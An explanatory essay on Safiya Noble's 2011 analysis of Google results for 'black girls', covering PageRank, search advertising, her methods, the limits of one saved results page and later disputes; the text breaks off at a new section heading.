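# Safiya Noble's study of Google results for Black women and girls, and what it shows about commercial search as a judge of knowledge

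## How does a search engine choose its results, and who is Safiya Noble?

On 18 September 2011 Safiya Noble, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, searched Google for the words "black girls" and saved the first page of results. Five of the first ten were pornographic or presented Black women and girls mainly through their looks and sexual appeal. Noble later printed the page in her book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), where she argued that Google, which earns its money from advertising, had become an authority on who people are, and a bad one. Whether she was right depends partly on how a search engine works.

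### From the web to a page of results

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. No central register of web pages exists, so Google runs programs called crawlers, which download a page and then follow its links to download more pages. Google analyses the words, images and videos on each page and stores this analysis in a very large database called the index. When somebody enters a query, Google looks up the matching pages in the index and puts them in order, a step called ranking. Most of the dispute about Noble's work concerns ranking. A query can match millions of pages, and most people never go past the first page of results, as Noble pointed out in an interview, Social Science Space's *Safiya Noble on Search Engines* (2024).

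Google's founders published the search engine's original design in 1998, when they were graduate students at Stanford. A journal has since reprinted their paper as Brin and Page (2012), *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual web search engine*. Their prototype covered 24 million pages. For every word, its index listed the pages that contained the word, along with the word's position, rough font size and capitalisation on each page.

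Matching words was not enough to produce a good ranking. Brin and Page reported that in November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial search engines returned its own search page in the top ten results when given its own name as a query. Very short pages also ranked too high, since a page with little on it except the words of the query looks like a near-perfect match. Brin and Page wanted additional evidence from outside the page itself, and they found it in links.

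### PageRank on a web of four pages

The idea comes from the study of academic citations, where researchers take the number of times others cite a work as a sign of its importance. PageRank treats a link as a citation, with two refinements. A link from a page with a high score counts for more, and a page with many links divides its influence among them. Brin and Page define the score of a page A as follows:

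PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [ PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ) ]

Here PR(A) is the PageRank of page A, T₁ to Tₙ are the n pages that link to A, and C(T₁) is the number of links going out of T₁. The damping factor d is a number between 0 and 1, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. With that value, every page gets 0.15 even if no other page links to it, and passes on 85% of its own score in equal shares to the pages it links to.

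Brin and Page also give a picture of what the score measures. Imagine a person who clicks on links at random, never goes back, and now and then gets bored and starts again on a random page. The more often this "random surfer" lands on a page, the higher its PageRank. (The paper contains two slips at this point. It gives d as the chance of getting bored, when the formula makes that chance 1 − d, or 15%. It also says that all the scores add up to one. With the formula as printed they add up to the number of pages, provided every page has at least one link out.)

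In an example web of four pages, H is a directory that links to X and Y, which each link back to H. Z links to X, and no page links to Z. Each score depends on other scores, so the computer starts with a guess, say 1 for every page, and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

| Page | Pages that link to it | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | X, Y | 1 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
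| X | H, Z | 1 | 1.425 | 1.064 |
| Y | H | 1 | 0.575 | 0.936 |
| Z | none | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

For X, the first round gives 0.15 + 0.85 × (1/2 + 1/1) = 1.425, because H has two links out and Z has one. The second round puts in the new scores of H and Z: 0.15 + 0.85 × (1.85/2 + 0.15/1) = 1.064. A third round changes nothing, so these are the final scores. (Real webs take longer to settle. Brin and Page needed a few hours on an ordinary workstation for 26 million pages.)

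X ranks above Y only because of Z, a page that nobody has linked to. If the owner of Y puts up two blank pages, each with a single link to Y, the same calculation on six pages puts Y ahead, 1.52 to 1.40, even though no reader has changed their mind about either page. Brin and Page called PageRank "an objective measure of its citation importance". It is objective as a count of links, but anyone who can create links can change a page's score.

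Noble, who trained in the field that invented citation analysis, adds that the comparison with scholarship is loose. Other scholars review an academic article before it is published, whereas a web page can link to other sites without any review. Even in scholarship, a citation count doesn't show whether the citing author accepted or rejected the work. Similarly, a page that links to a site to condemn it raises that site's score.

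PageRank gives each page one score, whatever people search for, so a search engine needs other information to match pages to a query. The prototype used the words on the page and in the links pointing to it, which meant that outsiders could help decide which searches returned a page. People soon exploited this with "Google bombs", in which many sites link to one target with the same phrase until a search for that phrase returns the target. Noble reproduces an example from 2005, in which the phrase was "miserable failure" and the target was George W. Bush.

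Google says it now uses hundreds of factors to rank pages, including the searcher's location, language and device. Some of its systems match a page to the meaning of a query even when the exact words differ. PageRank has changed a lot, according to Google, but it remains part of the core ranking systems.

### Search engine optimisation

Because ranking follows rules, site owners can design their pages and links to rank higher, a practice called search engine optimisation. Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* describes it in milder terms, as helping search engines to understand a site and helping users to find it. Much of the guide's advice is harmless, such as writing clear titles, using link text that describes the linked page, and thinking about which words a reader would search for. Google's rules forbid other methods, such as repeating a keyword over and over. The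 two blank pages in the example above are a small case of what Google calls link spam. In 2012, the year after Noble saved her results page, Google announced a system nicknamed Penguin to combat it.

Noble describes search engine optimisation as a multibillion-dollar industry that often works against Google's wishes. A page may therefore rank high because of its quality, because somebody worked to promote it, or both, and readers cannot tell which from the results page.

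### Organic and sponsored results

The results described so far are organic results, which means the ranking system sets their position and nobody buys it. Sponsored results are advertisements that appear with them because an advertiser bid on the search terms. Google's advertising product was called AdWords in 2011 and is now Google Ads.

An advertiser first chooses keywords. In the example from Google's *What you need to know about online marketing*, a florist picks "fresh flower delivery", writes an advertisement to match, and sets a maximum bid for each click. Each time somebody searches for that phrase or something close to it, Google runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want the place. The winner pays only if the searcher clicks, and often pays less than the maximum. If the florist's maximum is two dollars and thirty of the thousand people who see the advertisement click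 on it, the florist pays at most sixty dollars.

The highest bid does not always win. Google lists six factors that settle which advertisements appear and in what order:

- the bid
- the quality of the advertisement and of the page behind it
- a minimum standard that every advertisement must meet
- the context of the search, such as place, time and device
- how close the competing advertisements are to one another
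- the expected effect of extras such as a phone number

An advertiser with a more relevant advertisement can rank above a higher bidder. Google earns more from search terms that many advertisers want when many searchers click on the advertisements.

Google says that it accepts no payment to rank a page higher among the organic (unpaid) results, though Noble disputes that paid and organic results are as separate as this suggests. She cites surveys by the Pew Internet and American Life Project, a polling group, which found that 62% of search engine users did not know the difference between paid and unpaid results.

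### Suggestions and filters

Autocomplete also shapes what a person sees by suggesting ways to finish a query as they type. Google draws these suggestions from searches people have made, starting with common and trending ones that match the letters typed so far. In October 2013 an advertising campaign for the United Nations displayed suggestions Google had offered after "women should", including "stay at home" and "be slaves". Google has systems meant to hold back suggestions that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, but it admits that shocking ones can still get through.

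The other feature is Google's filter for explicit content, SafeSearch, which currently has three settings. "Filter" blocks explicit results and is the default when Google's systems indicate that the user may be under 18. "Blur", the default for everyone else, obscures explicit images, but Google notes that explicit text and links can still appear if they are relevant to the search. "Off" shows everything. These settings are little evidence of how SafeSearch worked in 2011, but they show that Google decides separately which results are relevant and which are fit to display.

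### Safiya Noble

Before becoming an academic, Noble spent twelve years in multicultural marketing, building brands and selling products to African Americans and Latinos. Part of her job was to keep clients from losing sales over racially insensitive campaigns. She has said that she, like many in the trade, believed companies must respect people of colour and attend to their needs, and that doing so would also open up markets. Google's results for "black girls" fell far short of that standard.

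Noble says she first saw these results in 2009, when a friend, André Brock of the University of Michigan, told her to see what came up. She was stunned, but thought they were an aberration that might pass. In the spring of 2011, while looking for something to do with her preteen stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, she typed the same words and again got a page full of pornography, with the children a few feet away. She had expected her own search history, full of Black feminist texts, to have changed the results by then.

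At the time, Noble was working towards a doctorate in library and information science at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Librarians have argued for decades about how catalogues classify people, and Noble approached Google as another classification system. Her supervisor, Linda Smith, had written about the flaws of citation analysis, the method behind PageRank.

Noble published the research in stages. The first piece for a general audience was *Missed Connections* (2012), an article in the spring issue of the feminist magazine *Bitch*. She called it a public version of her dissertation research. The dissertation, *Searching for black girls* (2012), followed that December. It combines content analysis, which sorts and counts what is on a page, with critical discourse analysis, which reads texts and images for the power relations they express and support. In October 2013 the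 journal *InVisible Culture* published *Google search* (2013). Its subtitle, "Hyper-visibility as a means of rendering black women and girls invisible", states its thesis.

New York University Press published *Algorithms of Oppression* in 2018, and the book brought the argument to a much wider public. Its title echoes Noble's own term, "algorithmic oppression", for discrimination that she holds is built into automated systems rather than an occasional fault. The first chapter covers commercial search from 2009 to 2015, and Noble warned that readers would have to treat it as history.

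She taught African American studies at Illinois after her doctorate and was at the University of Southern California's Annenberg School when the book appeared, as Howard (2018) noted in *The Surprising Reason Why All Google Searches Aren't Created Equal*. She then moved to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). By January 2024 she held an endowed chair in the social sciences there, with professorships in gender studies, African American studies and information studies. The MacArthur Foundation made her a fellow in 2021.

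### Algorithm audits

Google's ranking code is secret, so Noble could not inspect it, and neither can most people who study search engines. They rely on algorithm audits, which test a system from outside by giving it chosen inputs and recording what it returns. In a careful audit, the researcher changes one thing at a time. Someone who searches for "black girls" and "white girls" from the same computer, within the same minute and with the same settings, can attribute most of the difference in results to the changed word. Noble defends judging a system by its output with a comparison to broadcasting, where people can criticise a racist television programme without knowing how to build a cathode ray tube. The comparison works for judging what Google showed but is weaker for explaining why, because many different ranking rules could produce the same ten links.

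## What did Noble search for, and what did she find?

The results page that Noble printed and analysed comes from a search on 18 September 2011, when she was already studying how search engines present women and was collecting results pages as evidence. Retellings often have her stumbling on this page while looking for activities to share with her stepdaughter, but that was an earlier search, in spring 2011, two years after the one that André Brock prompted. By Noble's account in the book's first chapter, the spring search ended when she closed the laptop and turned to other plans, such as seeing a film.

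Noble's dates for the family search vary. In the book's introduction, she puts it in autumn 2010. She also gives 2010 in *Google Equates Black Girls With Sex; Why?*, an article she wrote for The Root in about 2013, where she says she was helping the girls with schoolwork. She may have made several such searches, or her memory of one may have changed. Her argument doesn't depend on the date, but the confusion is a reason to give the saved page more weight than her recollections.

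Noble typed two words, neither of them sexual. She told Chamberlain, an interviewer from the University of Illinois, in *Do Google search results reflect racial bias?* that she had used Google's default settings. In the book she describes the default level of the explicit-content filter as "moderate", a level that evidently let explicit listings through.

Noble's search history alone is unlikely to explain the results she found, because her students saw similar results in class. *What Search Engines Say About Women* (2012), her article for *Bitch*, describes an exercise in which she asked students to imagine a girl of eight or sixteen looking herself up on Google. A volunteer then typed "black girls" in front of the class. Students assumed they had done something wrong, so they tried putting the words in quotation marks and checked that the computer wasn't logged in to Gmail, in case somebody's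 past searches for pornography were affecting the results. The top result was still pornographic. These were informal trials in one part of the American Midwest, and Noble acknowledged that location could affect what came up.

Noble is less convincing when she writes in her 2013 journal article that Google had not yet launched its new personalisation tools at the time of the study. The same article cites 2011 research on how Google personalised its results, so some personalisation must already have existed. Her other point, that different users generally saw quite similar results, fits better with what happened in her classes.

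### The first ten results

In the 2013 article, Noble sorted the ten organic results. Five were sexualised or pornographic, and three were blogs about the social or cultural life of Black women and girls. One belonged to a British rock band called Black Girls, whose members were white men, and she coded it as unrelated to race or gender.

That accounts for nine of the ten results. Noble doesn't classify the tenth in the text, and the screenshot's caption gives only the search words and the date. The most likely candidate is Black Girls Rock!, a nonprofit that works to empower young women of colour, which she wrote in The Root was one of the ten results. But she may have already counted its site among the three blogs.

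The largest category is also a broad one. By putting "sexualised" and "pornographic" together, Noble leaves open how many of the five were pornography in the ordinary sense, although she wrote in The Root that more pornographic sites followed the first. She sets out no rules in the article for deciding borderline cases. A stricter count might therefore come out below five. It would not change the top result, which was explicit, and which a child typing those words would have seen first. (What a single page can establish about Google in general is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

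The band Black Girls is a useful case because its name matched the query, and some people who typed it presumably wanted the band's site. Noble calls the listing a co-optation of identity and suggests that the band owed its place to its fans and perhaps to search engine optimisation. The listing could also reflect an ambiguous query, since somebody might type "black girls" to find a band, pornography, a blog about hair, or material for a school report. A search engine has to predict which of these people want, and half of the results on this page matched a single prediction.

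Noble also looked for what was missing from the results. She found no emphasis on Black girls' achievements at school or on their interests, and even fashion, games and entertainment aimed at them got little space. Malia and Sasha Obama, who then lived in the White House and were probably the best-known Black girls in the country, did not appear on the page.

### The links and the advertisements

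Noble opened the top organic result and the first advertisement in the right-hand column to check whether the sites matched their descriptions. The top result was as explicit as its listing. The advertising was also sexual, even where its stated subject was dating or meeting people. When she reproduced this material in print, she erased faces and parts of bodies to protect the people shown.

She then went through the rest of the advertisements and judged them all to be pornographic or highly sexual. They showed Black women, apparently adults, and the product was sex. Noble doesn't say how many advertisements there were, so there may have been only a handful. Unlike the organic results, though, they show that advertisers had bid to appear beside these words and that Google took their money when people clicked. According to the extract from Noble's book in Time, Google did not block explicit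 content from its advertising system until 2014.

The women in the advertisements also show that the word "girls" is ambiguous. Pornography and dating sites use it for adult women, while schoolgirls use it for themselves and their friends. In *Bitch*, Noble objected both that the search engine treated women as "girls" and that actual girls who looked themselves up found pornography. She added that she did not object to people getting pornography when they search for "porn".

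### Reading the page in three steps

Besides counting results, Noble used a form of critical discourse analysis developed by the British linguist Norman Fairclough, which has three steps. The first, description, covers a text's word choice, order and layout, and what stands next to what. The second, interpretation, covers how people produce the text and how readers understand it. The third, explanation, relates the text to the society around it, especially to who holds power over whom.

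The top result shows how this works. At the first step, Noble noted that its short listing used a crude sexual noun four times for Black girls, in the most prominent position on the page. In the book she extends the count to the whole first page and finds 17 uses of a dozen words, though some of these, such as "big" and "action", are sexual only in context. (The book also gives four uses of the crude noun, but for the entire page. Both counts can be right only if no other result contained it.)

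In the second step, Noble asked how such a listing is made and read. She opened the links and listed the parties that help produce the meaning of a results page, including site owners, advertisers, optimisers, the ranking system and the people who search. Readers also bring their own expectations. Noble cites a 2005 Pew survey in which 64% of respondents thought search engines were a fair and unbiased source of information. Someone who believes that is likely to assume the first result is the most popular, the most credible, or both.

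Most of Noble's argument is in the third step, where she asks what kind of society makes such a page possible. Her answer is the history of racism and sexism in the United States, together with the profits to be made from sexual images of Black women. She says that she does not look closely at what Google or its advertisers intended. The title of her article also comes from this step. A first page has about ten results. If many of them are pornography, Black women and girls are highly visible as sexual objects, while their politics, work and ordinary lives become invisible.

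Noble reasonably argues that a count can show which words appear in a web address or an advertisement, but not what those words mean for a group with a particular history. If half the results for a car brand had been sexual, the count would have been the same, but hardly anybody would have thought the harm comparable. Her description, interpretation and explanation differ in how far another researcher could check them. Anyone with the saved page can repeat the description. The interpretation rests partly on surveys of searchers in general, since Noble did not ask people how they read this page. The explanation depends on how well the page fits a longer history.

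### The Jezebel

The history Noble had in mind centres on the Jezebel, a stereotype of Black women as sexually insatiable. She traces its use to slavery, when American law treated enslaved women as property and did not recognise them as possible victims of rape. The stereotype helped slaveholders justify sexual abuse, because it implied that Black women always wanted sex and so could not be wronged by it.

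Noble draws on the Jim Crow Museum of Racist Memorabilia at Ferris State University in Michigan, and prints a selection of Jezebel images covering more than a hundred years. The museum traces the stereotype to seventeenth-century European travellers who saw partly clothed people in Africa and took them to be lewd. Its researchers found that caricatures from the era of legal segregation sexualised Black children as well as women, which Noble cites as a reason to look closely at searches about girls. She sees the Jezebel figure today in music videos and pornography.

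The Jezebel's counterpart is the Mammy, a servant portrayed as too ugly and foolish for any man to want, and as someone to pity or laugh at. A third stereotype, the Sapphire, is angry and overbearing. Noble uses all three because her searches returned more than one kind of insult. The Jezebel dominated the results page for "black girls".

Noble uses the comparison with these older images to answer the objection that the page was a passing technical fault. A random fault could have produced anything, but the page repeated what Americans had been printing, filming and selling for generations. The resemblance is strong evidence that the page drew on ideas already in circulation, though it doesn't show how they got there. A web full of such material, a ranking system that favoured it, or the efforts of pornographers could each have produced the same likeness.

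Noble quotes a relevant caution from Jennifer Nash, who studies race and sexuality. Nash argues that critics too often link pornography to the exhibition of Sara Baartman, a South African woman put on display in Europe, and go no further. She wants them to examine how pornography uses race at a particular time and with a particular technology. A search page seems to differ from the museum's objects in an especially important way, because people who bought a racist souvenir knew what they were buying, while a girl who typed two ordinary words into Google had not asked for pornography.

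### Before and after September 2011

Noble kept repeating the search, at least once a month by her later account. In 2010 the first result had been a different explicit site, which had gone offline by the time she wrote about it in *Bitch*. The change made little difference to a person searching, but she took it as a sign that businesses were competing for the search terms, with the top place going to whoever could afford to win and hold it.

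Pornography stopped dominating the results during 2012, but Noble gives more than one date for the change. On 15 April she wrote on her website that Google had recently changed its algorithm and that pornography was no longer the main source of information about Black girls. In the 2013 article she dates the change to August 2012. The extract in Time puts it about five months after the *Bitch* article, which came out in the spring issue, so this roughly agrees with August. Perhaps the results improved in April, got worse and improved again, or perhaps she misdated a single change. Saved results pages from those months would show which, but none accompanies these statements. Noble makes the timeline less clear in the book, where she writes that explicit listings were still on the first page "just two years before" June 2016.

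In the same 2013 article, Noble reports that by the end of 2012 the first result for "black girls" was a site with a demeaning name. She wrote in The Root that the site played on stereotypes of Black women and girls for its readers' enjoyment, but was not pornographic. This is compatible with the August improvement, because a change that moves explicit pages down the ranking need not move insulting ones down too. Noble could not tell whether Google had changed its ranking or the site's owners had become better at optimisation.

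### The book's other searches

*Algorithms of Oppression* contains many more screenshots, which Noble collected over several years from different parts of Google. The main ones she made herself are these:

| Date | Part of Google | Search words |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Web results | "Asian girls", "Asian Indian girls", "Hispanic girls", "Latina girls", "American Indian girls", "white girls", "African American girls" |
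| 5 January 2013 | Images | "ugly" |
| 25 January 2013 | Autocomplete | "why are black people so", "why are black women so", "why are white women so" |
| 4 December 2014 | Images | "beautiful" |
| 15 September 2015 | Images | "professor style" |
| 7 April 2016 | Images | "doctor", "nurse" |
| 22 June 2016 | Video | "black girls" |

The three autocomplete searches make a good comparison because Noble did them all on the same day and changed only the group. The book's cover shows a list of suggestions for Black women: angry, loud, mean, attractive, lazy, annoying, confident, sassy and insecure. Six of the nine are unflattering, "attractive" and "confident" are compliments, and "sassy" could be either. Most of the list is closer to the Sapphire stereotype than to the Jezebel. Because Google draws its suggestions from what people have typed, they are better evidence about searchers than the ranked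 results are. Noble, however, criticizes the United Nations campaign that used such suggestions for blaming the public and not holding the search engine responsible.

The image searches were less controlled. Noble searched for "ugly" and "beautiful" nearly two years apart, so differences between the results could partly reflect changes at Google or on the web. She left the word "women" out of both searches, and treats the results as examples of standard ideas about beauty that women and people of colour often reject. When she searched for "professor style", she was logged in to her own account, but the pictures showed nobody like her, a Black woman and a professor. "So much for 'personalization'", she remarks. The search for "doctor" showed men and the search for "nurse" showed women, most of them white in both cases. When she searched for videos of "black girls" in 2016, she found mainly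 comic clips that relied on stereotypes, and the third result was a video by a white nationalist.

Some of the book's clearest comparisons come from people other than Noble. In June 2016 Kabir Ali, a Black high-school student in Virginia, filmed himself searching Google Images for "three black teenagers" and getting police mugshots. He changed "black" to "white" and got cheerful stock photographs. The same year a Twitter user found that "unprofessional hairstyles for work" returned pictures of Black women, while "professional hairstyles for work" returned white women. Both posts spread widely. People noticed these cases because the contrast was so stark, so we can't infer from them how often a pair of searches would turn out that way.

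The searches on other groups of girls matter most for judging the "black girls" page. The book's captions date them to 2011, although the extract in Time gives 2013. Noble writes that the results for all these groups, including white girls, turned girls into goods for sale, sexual objects or curiosities, and that Black girls fared far worse than the others when she began. But she gives no counts for the other pages to compare with the five in ten for "black girls", and says she did not examine them in depth. The evidence for the size of the gap is therefore her description and a set of screenshots.

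Her *Bitch* article partly separates the effect of race from that of the word "girls". According to Noble, searches for "Latinas" and "Asian women" led mainly to pornography, dating and fetishes, even though neither query contains "girls". "Black women" led to sites about angry Black women and articles on why they were supposedly less attractive. So the noun seems to have mattered for Black women, since "girls" brought up sexual results and "women" brought up contemptuous ones, but the word "girls" can't explain the results for the other two groups.

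There is also outside evidence for one of these searches. In 2010 Google introduced Google Instant, which showed results while a person was still typing. Veronica Arreola pointed out on the blog of the feminist magazine *Ms.* that it did not at first work for "Latinas", "lesbian" or "bisexual", because their first pages were full of explicit results. Google had dealt with this by switching off the feature for those words, a year before Noble saved her page.

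## How much can one page of results prove?

People use Noble's page of results from September 2011 to support several claims. A screenshot can prove the most modest of these claims but not the most ambitious.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| On 18 September 2011, half of Google's first ten results for "black girls" were sexualised | A dated copy of the page and a rule for counting |
| The page was typical of what people got for that query | Copies from many dates, places and users |
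| Black girls fared worse than white girls | Matched searches on both groups, counted by the same rule |
| Google's search in general treats women of colour this way | A set of queries chosen before anyone has seen the results |

The page almost certainly existed. Noble published a dated screenshot, her students got similar results in class, and the critics discussed below do not dispute it.

Noble's finding that half the results were sexualised has no sampling error, because she counted all ten results on the first page, which is all that most searchers see. People can still dispute how she classified each result. If she had instead drawn ten pages at random from the millions that match the query and found five sexualised, she could have said only, with 95% confidence, that the true share lay between about 19% and 81%. Her evidence is thin in other respects, because the count covers one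 query on one date, by one user in one place.

### Was it an ordinary day?

In *A Society, Searching*, the first chapter of her book, Noble (2018) describes her material as "a snapshot of the web, at a specific moment in time". In her 2013 article, she also accepts that Google might have put other results first at another moment. Yet she makes claims about many days from this one page of results. In the same passage of the article, she treats the page as showing how Black girls appear "on any given day", and in the book she calls it "emblematic of Google's ongoing dynamic".

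A search on a single date is weak evidence of what Google showed on other days. If explicit pages had topped the results on only one day in five, one search would still have had a one-in-five chance of finding them there. Thirty saved results pages from randomly chosen days would be far better evidence. If explicit pages topped the results on nine days out of ten, a researcher would find them there on all thirty days only about 4% of the time, so finding them there every time would suggest a rate above 90%.

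Noble has results from more than one date, but far fewer than thirty published pages of them. Her earlier searches, from 2009 on, also returned explicit results, and the top site changed, so the pattern did not depend on one site ranking high by chance. The book also prints image results for "black girls" from 3 April 2014 and video results from 2016, but these come from other parts of Google and can't be added to the same series.

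In spring 2012 Noble invited visitors to her website to run such searches themselves and told them they would see "a plethora of pornography". That prediction would have been risky if the page had been a fluke, because anyone could check it. It is reasonable to conclude that explicit pages often topped the results for this query between 2009 and early 2012. Noble published a full count for only one day, so we don't know whether they usually made up half of the first page.

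### Did other people see the same page?

Noble acknowledges that results varied with location and with the filter for explicit content. Her page shows the default filter setting, which is the right one for judging what Google served to people who had never changed the settings. A school with a stricter filter would presumably have seen different results. Her evidence is weaker on location, because her family search and classroom trials all took place in the same part of the United States.

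Personalisation has caused more disagreement. Ryan Burns argues in a *Book Review Symposium* for the geography journal *Antipode* that Google bases its results largely on what it knows about the searcher, such as past searches, demographics and location. He finds it unclear how much of what Noble shows comes from this personal data and how much from the algorithm. If the data mattered a great deal, her page of results would partly reflect what Google knew about her.

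Noble argues that personalisation mattered less in 2011 than the public believed. She cites a study from that year by Martin Feuz, Matthew Fuller and Felix Stalder, who found that Google's personalisation sorted people into groups, largely to match them with advertisers. In her 2018 interview with Howard, she said that money shapes what people find online far more than their own tastes do. None of this measures how much two people's results pages for "black girls" differed.

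Noble's better argument is that personalisation should have pushed pornography down the page, because she read Black feminist work. However, she also ran the query repeatedly and opened explicit results to study them, which could have led a system that learns from clicks to show her more of them. This can't explain her students' similar results. Personalisation may have changed the exact count, but it is unlikely to have put explicit results at the top.

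### The comparison with white girls

The claim that Black girls fared worse than white girls has much less evidence to support it. In 2013 Noble limited her article to "black girls" and left comparisons with other groups to future research. She then promised on her website that the book would cover Latinas, Asian women and white women. The book does include a search for "white girls", but it gives no count to compare with the five in ten.

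Favourable reviewers drew different conclusions from these searches. Christian (2019), in *Safiya Umoja Noble, Algorithms of Oppression*, writes that Noble searched for "white girls" and several other groups to answer the charge that her first result was a fluke, and that every search turned up something misogynistic, racist or otherwise unhelpful. This answers the charge well, but it does not show that Black girls fared worse. Rachelle Linner, reviewing the book in Technology and Society, lists the groups for which searches brought up pornography, and white girls are not among them. The publisher's description goes further and says the results for "white girls" are "radically different".

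A fair test would repeat the paired search on many days and count the results on both pages by the same written rule. It would also need a third query, "girls" alone. Noble argues, following the scholar George Lipsitz, that Americans tend to treat whiteness as the absence of race. If so, someone looking for books or games for white girls would probably just type "girls", and the people who type "white girls" would be an unusual group. If "girls" had also returned mostly explicit pages, the noun would account for much of what Noble found. A large gap between "girls" and "black girls" would show what the racial term added.

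### The dispute with a historian at the IEEE

In early February 2018, Alexander Magoun, a historian at the History Center of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), ran the two searches after reading the publisher's description of Noble's book on Amazon. Noble had posted a link to the page on Twitter.

Ferguson's *In Search of Black and White*, a column sympathetic to Magoun, lists the search results Magoun found. The results for "black girls" included Black Girls Code, a group that teaches girls to program, along with a dance compilation, a video of a fight, and articles from The Root and The Guardian. Every result for "white girls" concerned *White Girl*, a 2016 film about a young woman who tries to sell her boyfriend's cocaine. Magoun then posted from the IEEE History Center's account that the searches "don't quite match" Noble's thesis.

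Noble replied that she had written the book over several years, that search results change, and that her thesis did not rest on comparing two results. She asked whether Magoun had read the book. He answered that he was responding to the Amazon description and looked forward to the longer analysis. Other academics attacked him. History News Network's *Was This Technology historian plagiarized?*, published when a separate complaint arose against the IEEE, reported that some called his comments dismissive, inappropriate or racist. The day after the exchange, Magoun apologised from the same account for disrespectful remarks about a book "which I have not read", and Noble accepted his apology.

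The IEEE later deleted the apology along with the criticism. On 13 February it said that Magoun had posted the whole series without authorisation, and it apologised to Noble, according to Gizmodo's *Tech History Group Dedicated to Preserving Information* (2018). Noble told Gizmodo that the episode showed how often people dismiss research by women of colour. She also objected that the deletions made it look as if nothing had happened.

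So the critic had not read the book, which would have been hard to get before the 20 February release date given in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2018). But he had tested the statement he said he was testing, a present-tense prediction about what a reader would find, and his results did not match it. Noble writes in her introduction that searching for "black girls" no longer brought up nearly as many pornographic results as in 2011. The publisher's description was therefore out of date before the book appeared.

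Ferguson calls Magoun's post a fact check, which is fair as far as the description goes. But Magoun wrote of Noble's "thesis", and his two pages of results are weak evidence about that. They come from one user on one date, more than six years after the page in dispute. His search for "white girls" does show that the phrase can be a poor control, because a single film title dominated the whole page.

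### From a few cases to search in general

Noble's largest claim is that algorithmic oppression is "not just a glitch in the system" but fundamental to how the web operates. She is open about how small her evidence is. In the introduction she promises a close reading of "a few distinct cases", and in the first chapter she describes "only a handful of illustrative searches".

How Noble found some of her examples matters more than how many there are. She explains that because the results for "black girls" had improved, she also used new instances of racism and sexism that kept appearing in the news and on social media. People share search results that shock them, so her examples prove that such failures happen in more than one Google product, but not that they are typical for women of colour.

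Noble's study is better evidence that some failures last. She describes how searches for "Jew" brought up antisemitic sites. After complaints from the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, Google had posted an explanation of these results by 2005. When Noble ran the search in 2012, she still found antisemitic sites mixed with informative ones, and a box at the bottom of the page linking to Google's explanation. It is hard to call a problem a glitch when it persists for seven years after the company publicly acknowledged it. This case concerns a different group, though, so it supports her view of how search works more than her claim about women of colour.

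Most reviewers have not objected to the sampling. In Technology and Society, Linner, who had worked for search-related software companies for over twenty years, calls the book well researched and complains only that its politicised language is wearisome. Filipowich, in *Safiya Umoja Noble's Algorithms of Oppression*, praises its "methodological variety" but finds the two middle chapters of case studies somewhat redundant. Those chapters may add little to the theory, but a claim about search in general needs more cases, preferably including some that Noble did not choose for their bad results.

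Christian describes Noble's method as autoethnography, in which researchers use their own experience as data, and believes it firmly supports her claim that the problem is systemic. Whether it does depends on what "systemic" means. If it means that Google's system produced the page while working normally, one case could be enough, provided somebody can trace how that happened. If it means that most searches about women of colour go wrong in this way, more examples from one person's experience won't establish it.

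### Criticising results without seeing the code

Burns thinks the book falls short in tracing how Google's system produced the page. He points out that readers see only screenshots of the results, never an algorithm. Google often tests several versions of its ranking at once, and they interact, so an outsider can't tell which part caused a given result.

Burns also objects to how loosely scholars in this field use the word "algorithm". Some use it for anything that happens inside a system they can't inspect, while others use it for nearly any computation, even a recipe. Both uses make it hard to separate the algorithm from the software and databases around it. He credits Noble with distinguishing ordinary search results, the advertising system and search engine optimisation, but says she arguably conflates them again later.

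In her first chapter, Noble wrongly calls the advertising mechanism "an essential part of how PageRank prioritizes ads on a page". Google places ads by auction, not by PageRank. The mistake doesn't affect the results she saw in September 2011, but it weakens her account of why she saw them, since advertising is central to that account.

Noble had anticipated part of this criticism. The media scholar Alex Halavais had argued that everyone who uses a search engine should know how it works. Noble answers that people can criticise television without knowing how a set works. She adds that even an expert public could not change a system that a private company owns and keeps secret. She still calls technical knowledge "absolutely necessary" for anyone who wants to have a profound effect on these systems.

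The analogy is limited because everyone who watches a television programme sees the same thing, and a critic can replay it. Google assembles a new results page for each request, so a critic who wants to say what the public saw has to check what other people got. Noble's classroom trials therefore support her case better than the analogy does.

Working from one page also has a simpler defence. Nobody would demand a random sample of front pages before objecting to a racist one in a national newspaper, because the harm depends on how many people read it. Google had about two-thirds of the search market in 2012, by Noble's figures, and 83% of search engine users used it. If thousands of people typed "black girls" in September 2011 and got roughly what she got, the page did harm whether or not it was typical, but she gives no figure for how many did.

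### What a full audit would have added

Researchers who audit search engines try to rule out the explanations that Noble had to argue against. They change one thing at a time and use browsers with no history, and some run each search twice in identical browsers. Any difference between those two pages is noise, so a change in wording counts as having an effect only if it produces a larger difference. Two people classify the results separately by a written rule and report how often they agree.

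An auditor could pair each of six racial or ethnic groups with "girls" and "women" and run every search from ten cities daily for thirty days. This would produce 3,600 pages of results, or 7,200 with duplicate searches, although many of the links would recur. In 2011, such a study could have shown how much worse Black girls fared than other groups and whether the difference varied by city. Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh have since carried out a much larger audit than Noble's, described in a later section.

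Counting alone would not have shown what the results meant, which is why Noble also read her page closely. But her dissertation had already combined the two methods, and counting the results on her saved page for "white girls" in the same way would have given readers the comparison that the book lacks.

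## Why did a search for "black girls" return pornography?

Several causes could have produced the page that Noble saved in September 2011. Perhaps people who typed "black girls" mostly clicked on pornography, or the web had little else that matched those words. Pornographers may have been better than anyone else at search engine optimisation, or Google's advertising business may have influenced the organic results in their favour. Google may also have had a bad rule for handling queries with more than one meaning. These causes can work together, and only Google has the records that would show how much each contributed.

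### What searchers clicked

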